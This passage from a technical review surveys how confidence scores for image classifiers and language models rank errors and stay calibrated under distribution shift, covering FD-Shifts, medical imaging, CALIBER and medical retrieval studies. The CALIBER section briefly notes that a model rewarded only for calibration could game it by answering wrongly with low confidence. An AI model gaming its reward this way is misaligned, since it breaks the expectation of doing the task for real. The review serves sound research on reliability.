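ConfidNet beat both baselines on CAMELYON, before and after the change of hospital, but on iWildCam its AURC was more than twice that of the softmax. DeepGamblers had the lowest AURC of the four on ordinary CAMELYON slides and the highest on slides from the new hospital. The CAMELYON results varied a lot between training runs, so small differences there mean little. A score chosen because it did best on one of these datasets could easily do worse than the softmax on another.

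The Mahalanobis distance has a clearer pattern. The table gives its AUROC and that of the softmax for the vision transformer.

| Data and shift | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new places | 0.890 | 0.692 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 0.782 | 0.634 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 0.786 | 0.682 |
| CIFAR-100, damage | 0.873 | 0.818 |
| iWildCam, new species | 0.861 | 0.713 |
| SVHN, digits withheld from training | 0.938 | 0.973 |
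| CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 network, Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 0.953 | 0.983 |

The distance beat the softmax on AURC in eight of the eleven new-class tests and lost in every test of covariate shift. Like ALICE, the distance rates unfamiliar inputs as less trustworthy, even those the classifier gets right. The 2018 trust score uses a ratio of distances, which behaves differently far from the training data, so these results don't show how well it would have done.

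### Accuracy and ranking

AURC rises when accuracy falls, so a higher AURC doesn't prove that the ranking has got worse. On CAMELYON, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 73.9% on images from the new hospital. At the lower accuracy, perfect ranking would give an AURC of about 37 and random ranking about 261. The measured value was 143, roughly halfway between the two.

The highest (worst) AURC values in the benchmark can be the most misleading. A CIFAR-100 network had an AURC of 533 on a test that included house numbers. Even perfect ranking would have given about 469, because there were so many house numbers that only 20.6% of the predictions were right. The AUROC was a respectable 0.884.

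The appendix to FD-Shifts reports accuracy, AUROC and ECE separately, including results for the plain softmax on convolutional networks before and after each shift.

| Data and shift | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new places | 76.2% → 73.2% | 0.891 → 0.903 | 0.14 → 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, damage | 94.3% → 72.8% | 0.937 → 0.865 | 0.03 → 0.16 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 92.7% → 63.6% | 0.938 → 0.780 | 0.03 → 0.22 |
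| CAMELYON, new hospital | 94.0% → 73.9% | 0.892 → 0.712 | 0.01 → 0.14 |

When the cameras moved, accuracy barely changed and confidence ranked errors as well as before. It still ranked them well on corrupted photographs, at least on average over the five levels of corruption. It did much worse with unfamiliar subtypes or a new hospital, though still clearly better than guessing. The drop in accuracy doesn't predict how much the ranking worsens. Corruption and the new hospital lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but the new hospital lowered the AUROC more than twice as much.

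The softmax had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98 under new-class shift. These tests are easier in one respect, because they leave out the familiar images the classifier got wrong.

### A measure that separates the two

Traub and colleagues call their alternative to AURC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all cases, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC. They proved that it depends only on accuracy, a, and error-detection AUROC, A:

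$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The second term is the part that would remain with perfect ranking, and the first is the part added by imperfect ranking. We can therefore estimate how much of the deterioration on CAMELYON came from lower accuracy and how much from worse ranking. Using the accuracies and AUROCs in the table, and multiplying by 1,000 as before, AUGRC was about 8 before the shift and 90 after it. If accuracy had fallen but the AUROC had stayed at 0.892, AUGRC would have been about 55. The fall in accuracy therefore accounts for a little over half of the increase, and worse ranking accounts for the rest. On BREEDS, by the same calculation, the fall in accuracy accounts for about two thirds.

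AURC has no such formula, and a system can have a better AURC even when both its accuracy and its ranking are worse. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking than a dropout score, but a worse AURC. The cause was a handful of DeepGamblers' 446 errors that had very high confidence, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

Such a small number of images can matter because AURC gives heavy weight to errors among the most confident predictions. In a test of 9,000 images, the size FD-Shifts used for CIFAR-10, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 1.08 to AURC but only 0.11 to AUGRC. All 12 AURC scores for the convolutional network lay between 5.2 and 6.4, so one mislabelled photograph could change their order.

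Even when Traub and colleagues rescored the benchmark with AUGRC, no method consistently beat the softmax. Dropout improved it in most settings.

### Good calibration with poor ranking, and the reverse

Jaeger and colleagues argue in their appendix that a user who just has to accept or reject each prediction needs only a threshold chosen from past cases, not calibrated scores.

They also measured the ECE of every score under every shift. Some scores, such as distances, aren't probabilities, so they first converted these with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. They didn't recalibrate the softmax, so the figures don't compare the methods fairly. But the figures do include striking cases where a score's calibration was much better or worse than its ranking.

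A vision transformer trained on broad CIFAR-100 categories was tested on unfamiliar subtypes of them. The softmax score was much better at detecting the model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.818, while the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.576, barely better than guessing. But the Mahalanobis distance had the lower ECE, 0.03 against 0.15, so choosing between the scores by ECE would have selected the one that was worse at finding errors.

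The reverse happened when a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was given images of house numbers. The softmax had an ECE of 0.57 because it gave substantial confidence to images that the network couldn't get right. But its AUROC was 0.958 because it usually gave the familiar images even higher confidence.

### A rounding fault in the baseline

Jaeger and colleagues noticed that storing the raw outputs with fewer digits made the softmax much worse at finding errors. The same cause also affects the usual softmax calculation.

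A computer stores a confidence very close to 1 as exactly 1. With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where d is the gap between the raw outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the normal setting, any gap above about 17 gives exactly 1. Predictions with gaps of 18 and 30 are therefore tied, though the second should rank higher. In 64-bit arithmetic, these ties begin only at a gap of about 37.

Rounding doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy doesn't reveal the fault. The table shows how rounding affects the softmax's AUROC on ordinary test data.

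| Network and data | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Vision transformer, SVHN | 0.688 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

Rounding to 32 bits harmed the vision transformer more than the convolutional network because the transformer was more confident. On CIFAR-10, it affected 82% of the transformer's predictions, cut the AUROC by 9 points and raised the AURC from 0.95 to 3.48. For the convolutional network, the difference between 32 and 64 bits was negligible.

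In any study that compared a new score with a 32-bit softmax on a very confident network, the new score may therefore have beaten an artificially weak baseline. Scores that use the raw outputs directly avoid this problem, so they have an advantage unrelated to the idea behind them. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the raw outputs to 64 bits, as they did for their main results, or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. The second remedy suggests that temperature scaling could sometimes appear to improve ranking only because it breaks ties.

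### Silent failures in medical images

FD-Shifts has only one medical dataset. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) applies the same approach to four medical tasks. It defines a silent failure as a wrong prediction that the confidence score doesn't detect. It compares nine scores on damaged images, images from new sites or laboratory batches, and unfamiliar variants of a disease.

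The table gives AURC for the plain softmax as a percentage.

| Task | Ordinary | Damaged | New site or batch | New variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | | 12.1 |

The skin-lesion classifier labels each lesion benign or malignant. It seemed almost perfect on ordinary images and did well on images from another clinic. On lesion types absent from its training data, about half of its accepted predictions were wrong, averaged over all confidence thresholds. Even with the best of the nine scores, the figure was 45.5%, so rejecting low-confidence cases would have helped little.

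Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the scores reliably prevents silent failures and that none consistently beats the softmax. The dropout version of the softmax did best overall. They also say that the other methods failed to beat the softmax even in the settings those methods were designed for, but their table does not fully support this. DeepGamblers did better on ordinary microscope images, with an AURC of 10.6, against 13.3 for the softmax and 12.6 for the dropout version. On images from new batches, it did worse than the softmax, with 38.1 against 32.4.

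Even two shifts of the same kind could affect a method in opposite ways. One method performed best on skin images from a clinic in New York but poorly on images from one in Barcelona. Dropout helped on brightened chest X-rays but hurt on darkened ones. A successful test at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a method will work at another.

Bungert and colleagues also built a tool that plots a network's internal features, and used it to look for causes of errors. Some malignant lesions from the New York clinic were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and the network placed them deep among the benign ones. This resembles the laboratory example, in which a new instrument moved samples of class A into the middle of class B. A trust score computed from the same features would probably have been high for these mistakes too, because the nearest training examples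 were benign.

### Using the raw outputs differently

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, looked for a better score that needs neither retraining nor the original training data. They tested classifiers on mixtures of ordinary images, covariate-shifted images and images from new classes, and counted every wrong prediction as an error, whatever its cause.

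Liang and colleagues' simplest score is the margin, the gap between the largest and second-largest raw outputs. At low temperatures, the softmax score ranks predictions in the same order as the margin. Rescaling the outputs doesn't change the margin's ranking, so there is no temperature to choose. Liang and colleagues expect the margin to work under moderate shifts because the resulting errors tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where the margin is small. For images of new classes, they expect no class to score clearly above the rest.

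Their simulation supports the first point within limits. The margin ranked predictions best when they moved the data points slightly. When they moved the points far enough to mix the classes thoroughly, the margin kept its advantage only when many cases were rejected.

The next table shows results for EVA, a large ImageNet classifier. The first figure in each cell is the average error rate, in per cent, over thresholds that accept up to a tenth of the images. The second is AURC, the average over all thresholds. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distances between the raw outputs for an image and those for the two closest familiar examples.

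| Test images | Softmax | Margin | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.20, 3.38 | 0.16, 2.39 | 0.99, 4.58 |
| Ordinary and damaged | 4.52, 5.93 | 0.24, 4.77 | 1.22, 6.78 |
| Ordinary and new classes | 13.1, 12.6 | 1.04, 11.7 | 1.18, 10.8 |

The margin has a very large advantage over the softmax among the most confident predictions. It has this advantage on ordinary images too, where the softmax made nearly as many errors in its most confident tenth as it did on average. The margin was therefore mostly correcting a poor score, and the correction still worked after the shift. Hekler and colleagues found EVA underconfident, and Cattelan and Silva's largest gains also came from underconfident classifiers, which suggests a common cause.

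On other tasks, the margin and the softmax performed about equally. On iWildCam pictures from both familiar and new places, AURC was 10.0% for the margin and 10.1% for the softmax. On Amazon reviews by both familiar and new users, it was 14.2% for the margin and 14.0% for the softmax.

The nearest-neighbour score had the lowest AURC on the mixture with new classes but did worse than the softmax on the other two. The Mahalanobis distance showed the same pattern in FD-Shifts. Liang and colleagues also combined all three kinds of image in a single test, where the margin did best. But fewer than 2% of those images belonged to new classes, so the result is weak evidence about performance on new classes.

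A follow-up, *Know When to Abstain* (2025), describes any mixture of data by two distributions, one for the inputs that the classifier gets right and one for those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ideal score is the likelihood ratio between them. A user does not need to decide which kind of shift has occurred, but still has to estimate both distributions for data that may not resemble any labelled examples.

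### Thresholds chosen before the shift

AUROC and AURC describe how well a score could work with a suitable threshold, but a clinic has to choose its threshold before it has labelled scans from the new scanner. The error rate on accepted cases can rise sharply even when the score still ranks predictions usefully, as happened in one of Model B's shifts.

Jaeger and colleagues tested this with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. They used held-out images to choose a threshold that should keep the error rate on accepted images below 15%. The threshold worked on ordinary test images but began to fail as they corrupted the images. This limits their argument that a user who only accepts and rejects cases doesn't need calibration. Like a fixed temperature, a threshold chosen on old data fails because the accuracy at a given score has changed.

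In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They trained a small network, called a probe, on a model's internal features to raise an alarm before the robot fails. From failed attempts, they used only the moments before things went wrong, so that the probe would learn the signs of a coming failure rather than those of one that had already happened. On unfamiliar tasks, the probe improved on the strongest learned alternative by up to 30% on their measure of early detection.

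"Calibrated" in their title refers to the alarm threshold, not probabilities. They use recorded attempts to choose a threshold that should, with high probability, keep the rate of false alarms at or below a set maximum and the rate of failures caught in time at or above a set minimum. The procedure met both targets in every run where it could certify a threshold, while earlier methods met them in 57% to 71% of runs.

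On tasks absent from the calibration data, the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% for the earlier methods. The guarantee assumes that new attempts resemble the recorded ones, and Podolinsky and colleagues could only measure how often it held when the attempts differed.

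## 2020 to 2026: the same distinction in language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many differently worded texts can give the same answer. So researchers have to decide what counts as the model's confidence before they can measure calibration or ranking.

### What counts as confidence

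In a multiple-choice test, a language model gives each option a probability, and the largest one is comparable to a classifier's maximum softmax probability. For a free-form answer, researchers can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but the product also depends on how many ways the answer can be worded.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and use the share of answers that agree as its confidence. If seven of ten answers name Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups answers by meaning and finds that the resulting confidence is often calibrated, though only for certain settings and types of question. The simplest approach is to ask the model for a percentage, which this section calls its stated confidence.

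Any of these can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model's confidence always equals its overall accuracy, as Model A's does. A language model that is right on 80% of questions could do this by giving every chosen option a probability of 0.8, repeating its main answer in eight of ten attempts on each question, or writing "80%" every time.

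Agreement across five attempts can take only a few values, and stated confidence percentages are often too high. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore evaluates both measures by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### Early work: questions from mixed sources

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied the problem with BERT, a language model that is small by current standards. The paper used a version trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. This version answers each question by marking a span of words in the passage. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other sets, such as trivia or questions about news stories. Every passage contained the answer, so this is a covariate shift. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but 18%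 to 48% of those in the other sets.

Kamath and colleagues compared the softmax with a separate error predictor, a random forest that estimates whether BERT's answer is right. Its inputs are the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the five sets other than the one being tested. They call it a calibrator but judge it mainly by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers right.

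| Confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, SQuAD and another set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Softmax averaged over dropout | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Error predictor with dropout | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the error predictor closed just under a third of the gap between the softmax and a perfect ranking. Averaging over dropout did slightly better but needed 30 runs of the model per question.

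The softmax did badly because answers with the same confidence were right at different rates depending on the source of the question. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. If equal numbers of both kinds of question had that score, 62.5% of the answers would be right, and the score would look almost perfectly calibrated. This is an example of grouping loss, in which one score covers groups with very different chances of being right. Passage length helped the error predictor because it differs between the sets and so gives some indication of where a question came from. Without passage length, the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

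When all the test questions came from one source, the error predictor had almost no advantage over the softmax. A model can be overconfident on unfamiliar questions and still rank them correctly against each other, but when they are mixed with familiar questions, the overconfidence places too many of them above the familiar ones. Calibration therefore affects ranking more in a mixture than on a single source, because a calibration error that differs between groups becomes a ranking error.

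The result has two limitations. The figures assume the best threshold for the test data, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Also, Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the error predictor's most confident mistakes on trivia questions and found that 62 were acceptable answers that the scoring had marked wrong.

A low overall ECE can hide the same problem in newer systems. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models partly on requests to voice assistants. After temperature scaling, one model had an ECE of 0.045 across all Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times. According to the paper, part of this gap arises because small groups inflate the ECE.

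### How training changes the confidence

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models are typically well calibrated after their initial training on large amounts of text. Later training, which makes them more useful, often leaves them highly confident in right and wrong answers alike. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared two kinds of later training: training on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer right. Reinforcement learning improved performance more but produced extreme overconfidence, while training on examples gave much better calibration, even under distribution shift.

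Overconfident models can still rank their answers well by confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well in several open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, even though their ECE was high. Their confidence tended to jump from near 0 to near 1 once accuracy passed a certain level, which the paper attributes to reinforcement learning.

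The form of confidence can matter as much as the model. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Llama-2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. Each cell gives the figure for the first task, then the second.

| Model | Accuracy | Average softmax | Average stated confidence |
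|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 85.5%, 89.0% | 84.9%, 90.4% | 99.0%, 99.0% |
| 13 billion parameters | 88.3%, 89.1% | 83.2%, 90.7% | 98.7%, 98.8% |
| 70 billion parameters | 91.1%, 92.3% | 80.2%, 92.1% | 89.8%, 93.8% |

The smallest model's softmax confidence was close to its accuracy on both tasks, but its stated confidence was about 99% on each. If the model states nearly the same number every time, relabelling those numbers can fix its calibration but can't help separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Rai and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure that separation, and their test data came from the same sources as the training data.

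Their softmax results also show that a weaker model can have a lower ECE. On the sentence task, the smallest model had an ECE of 0.013 and the largest 0.110, because the largest was underconfident. But the largest was more accurate and had the better Brier score, 0.170 against 0.220. Rescaling its probabilities could have removed much of its calibration error.

### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

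Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained such models to state their confidence twice, once before the reasoning and once after the answer. They argue that the two statements need different targets, because there is no answer to judge before the reasoning.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right six times. The target for the first confidence is 0.75 every time. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. For each confidence, the model receives a reward of one minus the squared difference between the confidence and its target. It also receives a separate reward for a right answer. Without that reward, a model could do well by answering wrongly and stating low confidence.

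Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested them, without further training, on three other sets:

- GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, of which they used the 198 in its Diamond subset.
- TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, of which they used 1,000.
- SimpleQA has 4,326 factual questions, and every version of the models got only about 5% of them right.

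They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, in which the model states a single confidence. RLCR uses the result of each attempt as the target, COREA-lite uses the success rate over several attempts, and DCPO-lite uses a mixture of the two. In all three, the model states its confidence after the answer. CoCA-lite also uses the success rate as the target, but the model states its confidence before the reasoning. The table gives ECE, then error-detection AUROC, for the larger model. CALIBER's figures use its second confidence.

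| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.162, 0.528 | 0.400, 0.503 | 0.418, 0.509 | 0.942, 0.506 |
| RLCR | 0.029, 0.807 | 0.130, 0.618 | 0.144, 0.808 | 0.437, 0.670 |
| COREA-lite | 0.039, 0.787 | 0.090, 0.733 | 0.183, 0.868 | 0.492, 0.683 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.023, 0.508 | 0.190, 0.571 | 0.183, 0.495 | 0.756, 0.487 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.027, 0.811 | 0.100, 0.697 | 0.119, 0.839 | 0.374, 0.599 |
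| CALIBER | 0.022, 0.797 | 0.025, 0.731 | 0.111, 0.857 | 0.399, 0.673 |

On TriviaQA, COREA-lite and CoCA-lite had the same ECE, 0.183. COREA-lite was very good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.868, while CoCA-lite was no better than guessing.

CoCA-lite also had almost the lowest ECE on mathematics. Its accuracy was 83% there, 61% on GPQA, 62% on TriviaQA and 5% on SimpleQA. A model that stated about 80% confidence for every question would get the same four ECE figures. That confidence happens to be close to CoCA-lite's accuracy on mathematics, so CoCA-lite looked calibrated there but not on the other three.

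Finlay and colleagues describe a mechanism that probably explains this. Their training procedure compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with higher rewards. The success rate is the same for every attempt, so if the model states similar confidences each time, the rewards for confidence are also similar and the model learns little from them. Rewards for right answers vary much more and dominate the training. When the researchers trained CALIBER on all its rewards from the start, its first confidence collapsed to a few values. They avoided this by training that confidence alone for the first 100 steps of 500, or 400 steps for the smaller model.

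Rewarding only correct answers had a similar effect. The smaller model's ECE on mathematics barely changed with training, from 0.208 to 0.211, but its AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502. The final ECE equals one minus the model's accuracy of 0.789, as it would if the model always stated 100% confidence.

CALIBER had the lowest ECE on three of the four sets, but COREA-lite ranked answers slightly better on all three unfamiliar sets. Finlay and colleagues tested the choice of targets by swapping them between the two confidences. On TriviaQA, the larger model's ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256, while its AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.840. Matching each confidence to its target therefore mainly improved calibration.

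They chose the stage of training to use for each method based on results on the mathematics test, so those figures slightly overstate how well the methods work. The figures for the other three sets don't have this problem. The simplified methods leave out parts of the originals, so CoCA-lite's failure doesn't show that the original CoCA fails.

### Medical questions where the ranking fails

Some medical question-answering systems search the literature only when the model's confidence is low. They need confidence scores that rank questions well, so that the right ones go to the search. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three sets. The main confidence score was the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options.

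| Question set | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence worked well for deciding when to search on the two sets where searching made little difference, but it was close to useless on the specialist questions, where searching helped most. The best threshold for those questions triggered a search every time.

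She and colleagues call the confidence "well calibrated" on the easier sets, but they measured AUROC, not calibration. Their finding is that the ranking failed, which is worse news for the system, because recalibration can't repair it. They tried five versions of the margin:

- The unchanged margin had an AUROC of 0.506.
- Reversing the order gave 0.494, as it must.
- Reshaping the scores while keeping their order left the AUROC at 0.506.
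- Weighting each question by its resemblance to MedQA gave 0.503. The weights could tell that a question was unfamiliar, but not whether the model would get it right.
- Combining reshaping and weighting gave 0.507.

On 200 of the specialist questions, they also compared the margin with four other signals: the largest option probability, the spread of the probabilities (entropy), agreement among five answers, and stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.522 because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. The margin and the other three signals had AUROCs of about 0.39, which would mean that higher confidence went with more errors.

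That last result is doubtful. The margin's AUROC on MedXpertQA is 0.51, 0.45 or 0.39 in different parts of the study, with no clear explanation for the differences. With only about 30 right answers among 200 questions, the AUROC of a useless score could easily differ from 0.5 by 0.06 by chance, and sometimes by more. The figures support the conclusion that confidence was a poor guide to correctness, but not that it was reliably higher on wrong answers.

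Low accuracy also limits the AUROC that any score could reach on these questions. Each has ten options, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. If the model reliably answered some questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest, an accuracy of 14.8% would mean that it reliably answered only about 5% of them, and nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. No score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a score that perfectly separated the reliable answers from the guesses would have an AUROC of about 0.68.

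She and her colleagues tested the stated confidence of five newer models on 200 questions per set. These models got more of the specialist questions right, and luck explains much less of their results. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then AUROC.

| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5%, 0.869 | 57.5%, 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0%, 0.842 | 45.0%, 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0%, 0.815 | 31.0%, 0.532 |
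| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0%, 0.542 | 41.0%, 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0%, 0.461 | 30.5%, 0.493 |

She and colleagues say the pattern holds for all five. It is clear for the first three, whose confidence ranked answers well on the licensing exam and poorly on specialist questions. For DeepSeek and Kimi, stated confidence was close to useless even on the exam, though DeepSeek made only eight errors there, too few for a precise AUROC.

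By the same reasoning about guesses, Qwen3.7-Plus could have reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on the specialist questions. It reached 0.614, so most of its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 must have a cause other than guessing.

### When the order holds up better

She and colleagues contrast their result with RAPCal, a 2026 method by Hu and colleagues. RAPCal builds on the observation that a model's absolute confidence fails under distribution shift while the order of its scores stays more stable. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) makes a similar argument for models that handle both images and text. It suggests that many shifts make all questions somewhat harder without changing which ones are easiest. Adding the same constant to every raw score then corrects the average confidence and leaves the ranking unchanged.

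In the CALIBER experiments, when COREA-lite's larger model moved from mathematics to TriviaQA, its accuracy fell from 83% to 57% and its ECE rose from 0.039 to 0.183, but its AUROC improved from 0.787 to 0.868. Labelled trivia questions would have been enough to repair the calibration. CALIBER had the opposite problem on GPQA, where its ECE barely changed, from 0.022 to 0.025, but its AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.731.

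So how stable the order is depends on the shift, and a developer needs some labelled examples from the new task to check it. RAPCal's approach of preserving the order can work if the order still carries information, but on MedXpertQA it carried almost none.

Other studies of shifted tasks measure calibration or thresholds without separately reporting how the shift affected the ranking. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated scores on mathematics questions in some languages and tested them on others. An agreement-based score had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Another version, which uses token probabilities, had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the agreement score under every kind of shift tested.

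Even a change of prompt can make a confidence threshold unreliable. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold chosen with an ordinary prompt still worked when the wording became more formal, with an error rate of 7.8% on the questions answered. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same threshold let the model answer 67% of the questions, but with too many errors. A new threshold reduced the errors, but the model then answered only 36%. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that ECE, the Brier score and AUROC don't account for how much a model's confidence score varies when a question is reworded.

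### Distances in language models

The 2018 trust score is hard to apply to text that a language model writes, because it requires a predicted class and a nearest other class, and a free-form answer has neither. Treating multiple-choice letters as classes doesn't solve this, because questions whose answer is "B" have nothing else in common. The model's original training data are also enormous and usually secret, so a user can't search them for neighbours.

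Researchers have instead measured the Mahalanobis distance from familiar examples. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) note that this distance works well for classifying text and for recognising unfamiliar text. But it did much worse than trivial baselines when others used it to decide which written answers to reject. On the image benchmarks, the distance also did better on new classes than on errors among known ones.

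Vazhentsev and colleagues suspected that averaging the features of a whole answer discards useful information, so they measure a distance for each token:

1. Collect answers to a set of training prompts and keep the tokens from those that meet a standard of correctness.
2. At each layer of the network, find the centre and spread of these tokens' features.
3. For a new answer, measure each token's distance from the centre at every layer, then average over the tokens.
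4. Use a linear model, fitted on other answers of known quality, to turn the distances into one score. One version also uses the probability of the whole answer.

Keeping only tokens from good answers serves a similar purpose to the trust score's 2018 filter, which removed isolated examples. Another version subtracts the distance to a collection of general text, so the score depends on whether an answer is closer to good answers than to ordinary writing. The trust score makes a similar comparison by dividing one distance by another.

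The method improved substantially on earlier scores across eleven datasets, and Vazhentsev and colleagues report that it also generalised well to unfamiliar kinds of data. Most of the evidence on distances for images is less encouraging. However, the method learns from answers of known quality, an advantage that neither the trust score nor a plain softmax has.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler distance for models that classify the emotion in a text, measuring how far the text's internal features lie from the boundary between two emotions. This distance is more like the margin than the trust score. Misclassified texts lay closer to the boundary, and after fitting, the ECE was 0.011 for one model and 0.007 for another. The test data were ordinary held-out examples.

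A broader comparison suggests that these scores may not carry over to new tasks. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested how well 46 scores, including Mahalanobis distances, identified hallucinations across three models and four tasks. They counted a statement as a hallucination if the supplied text or the model's expected knowledge didn't support it. The link between scores and hallucinations varied widely and was often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed substantially between tasks and models. In one task, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the supplied text doesn't support it, so a score that finds false answers well could still do badly there.
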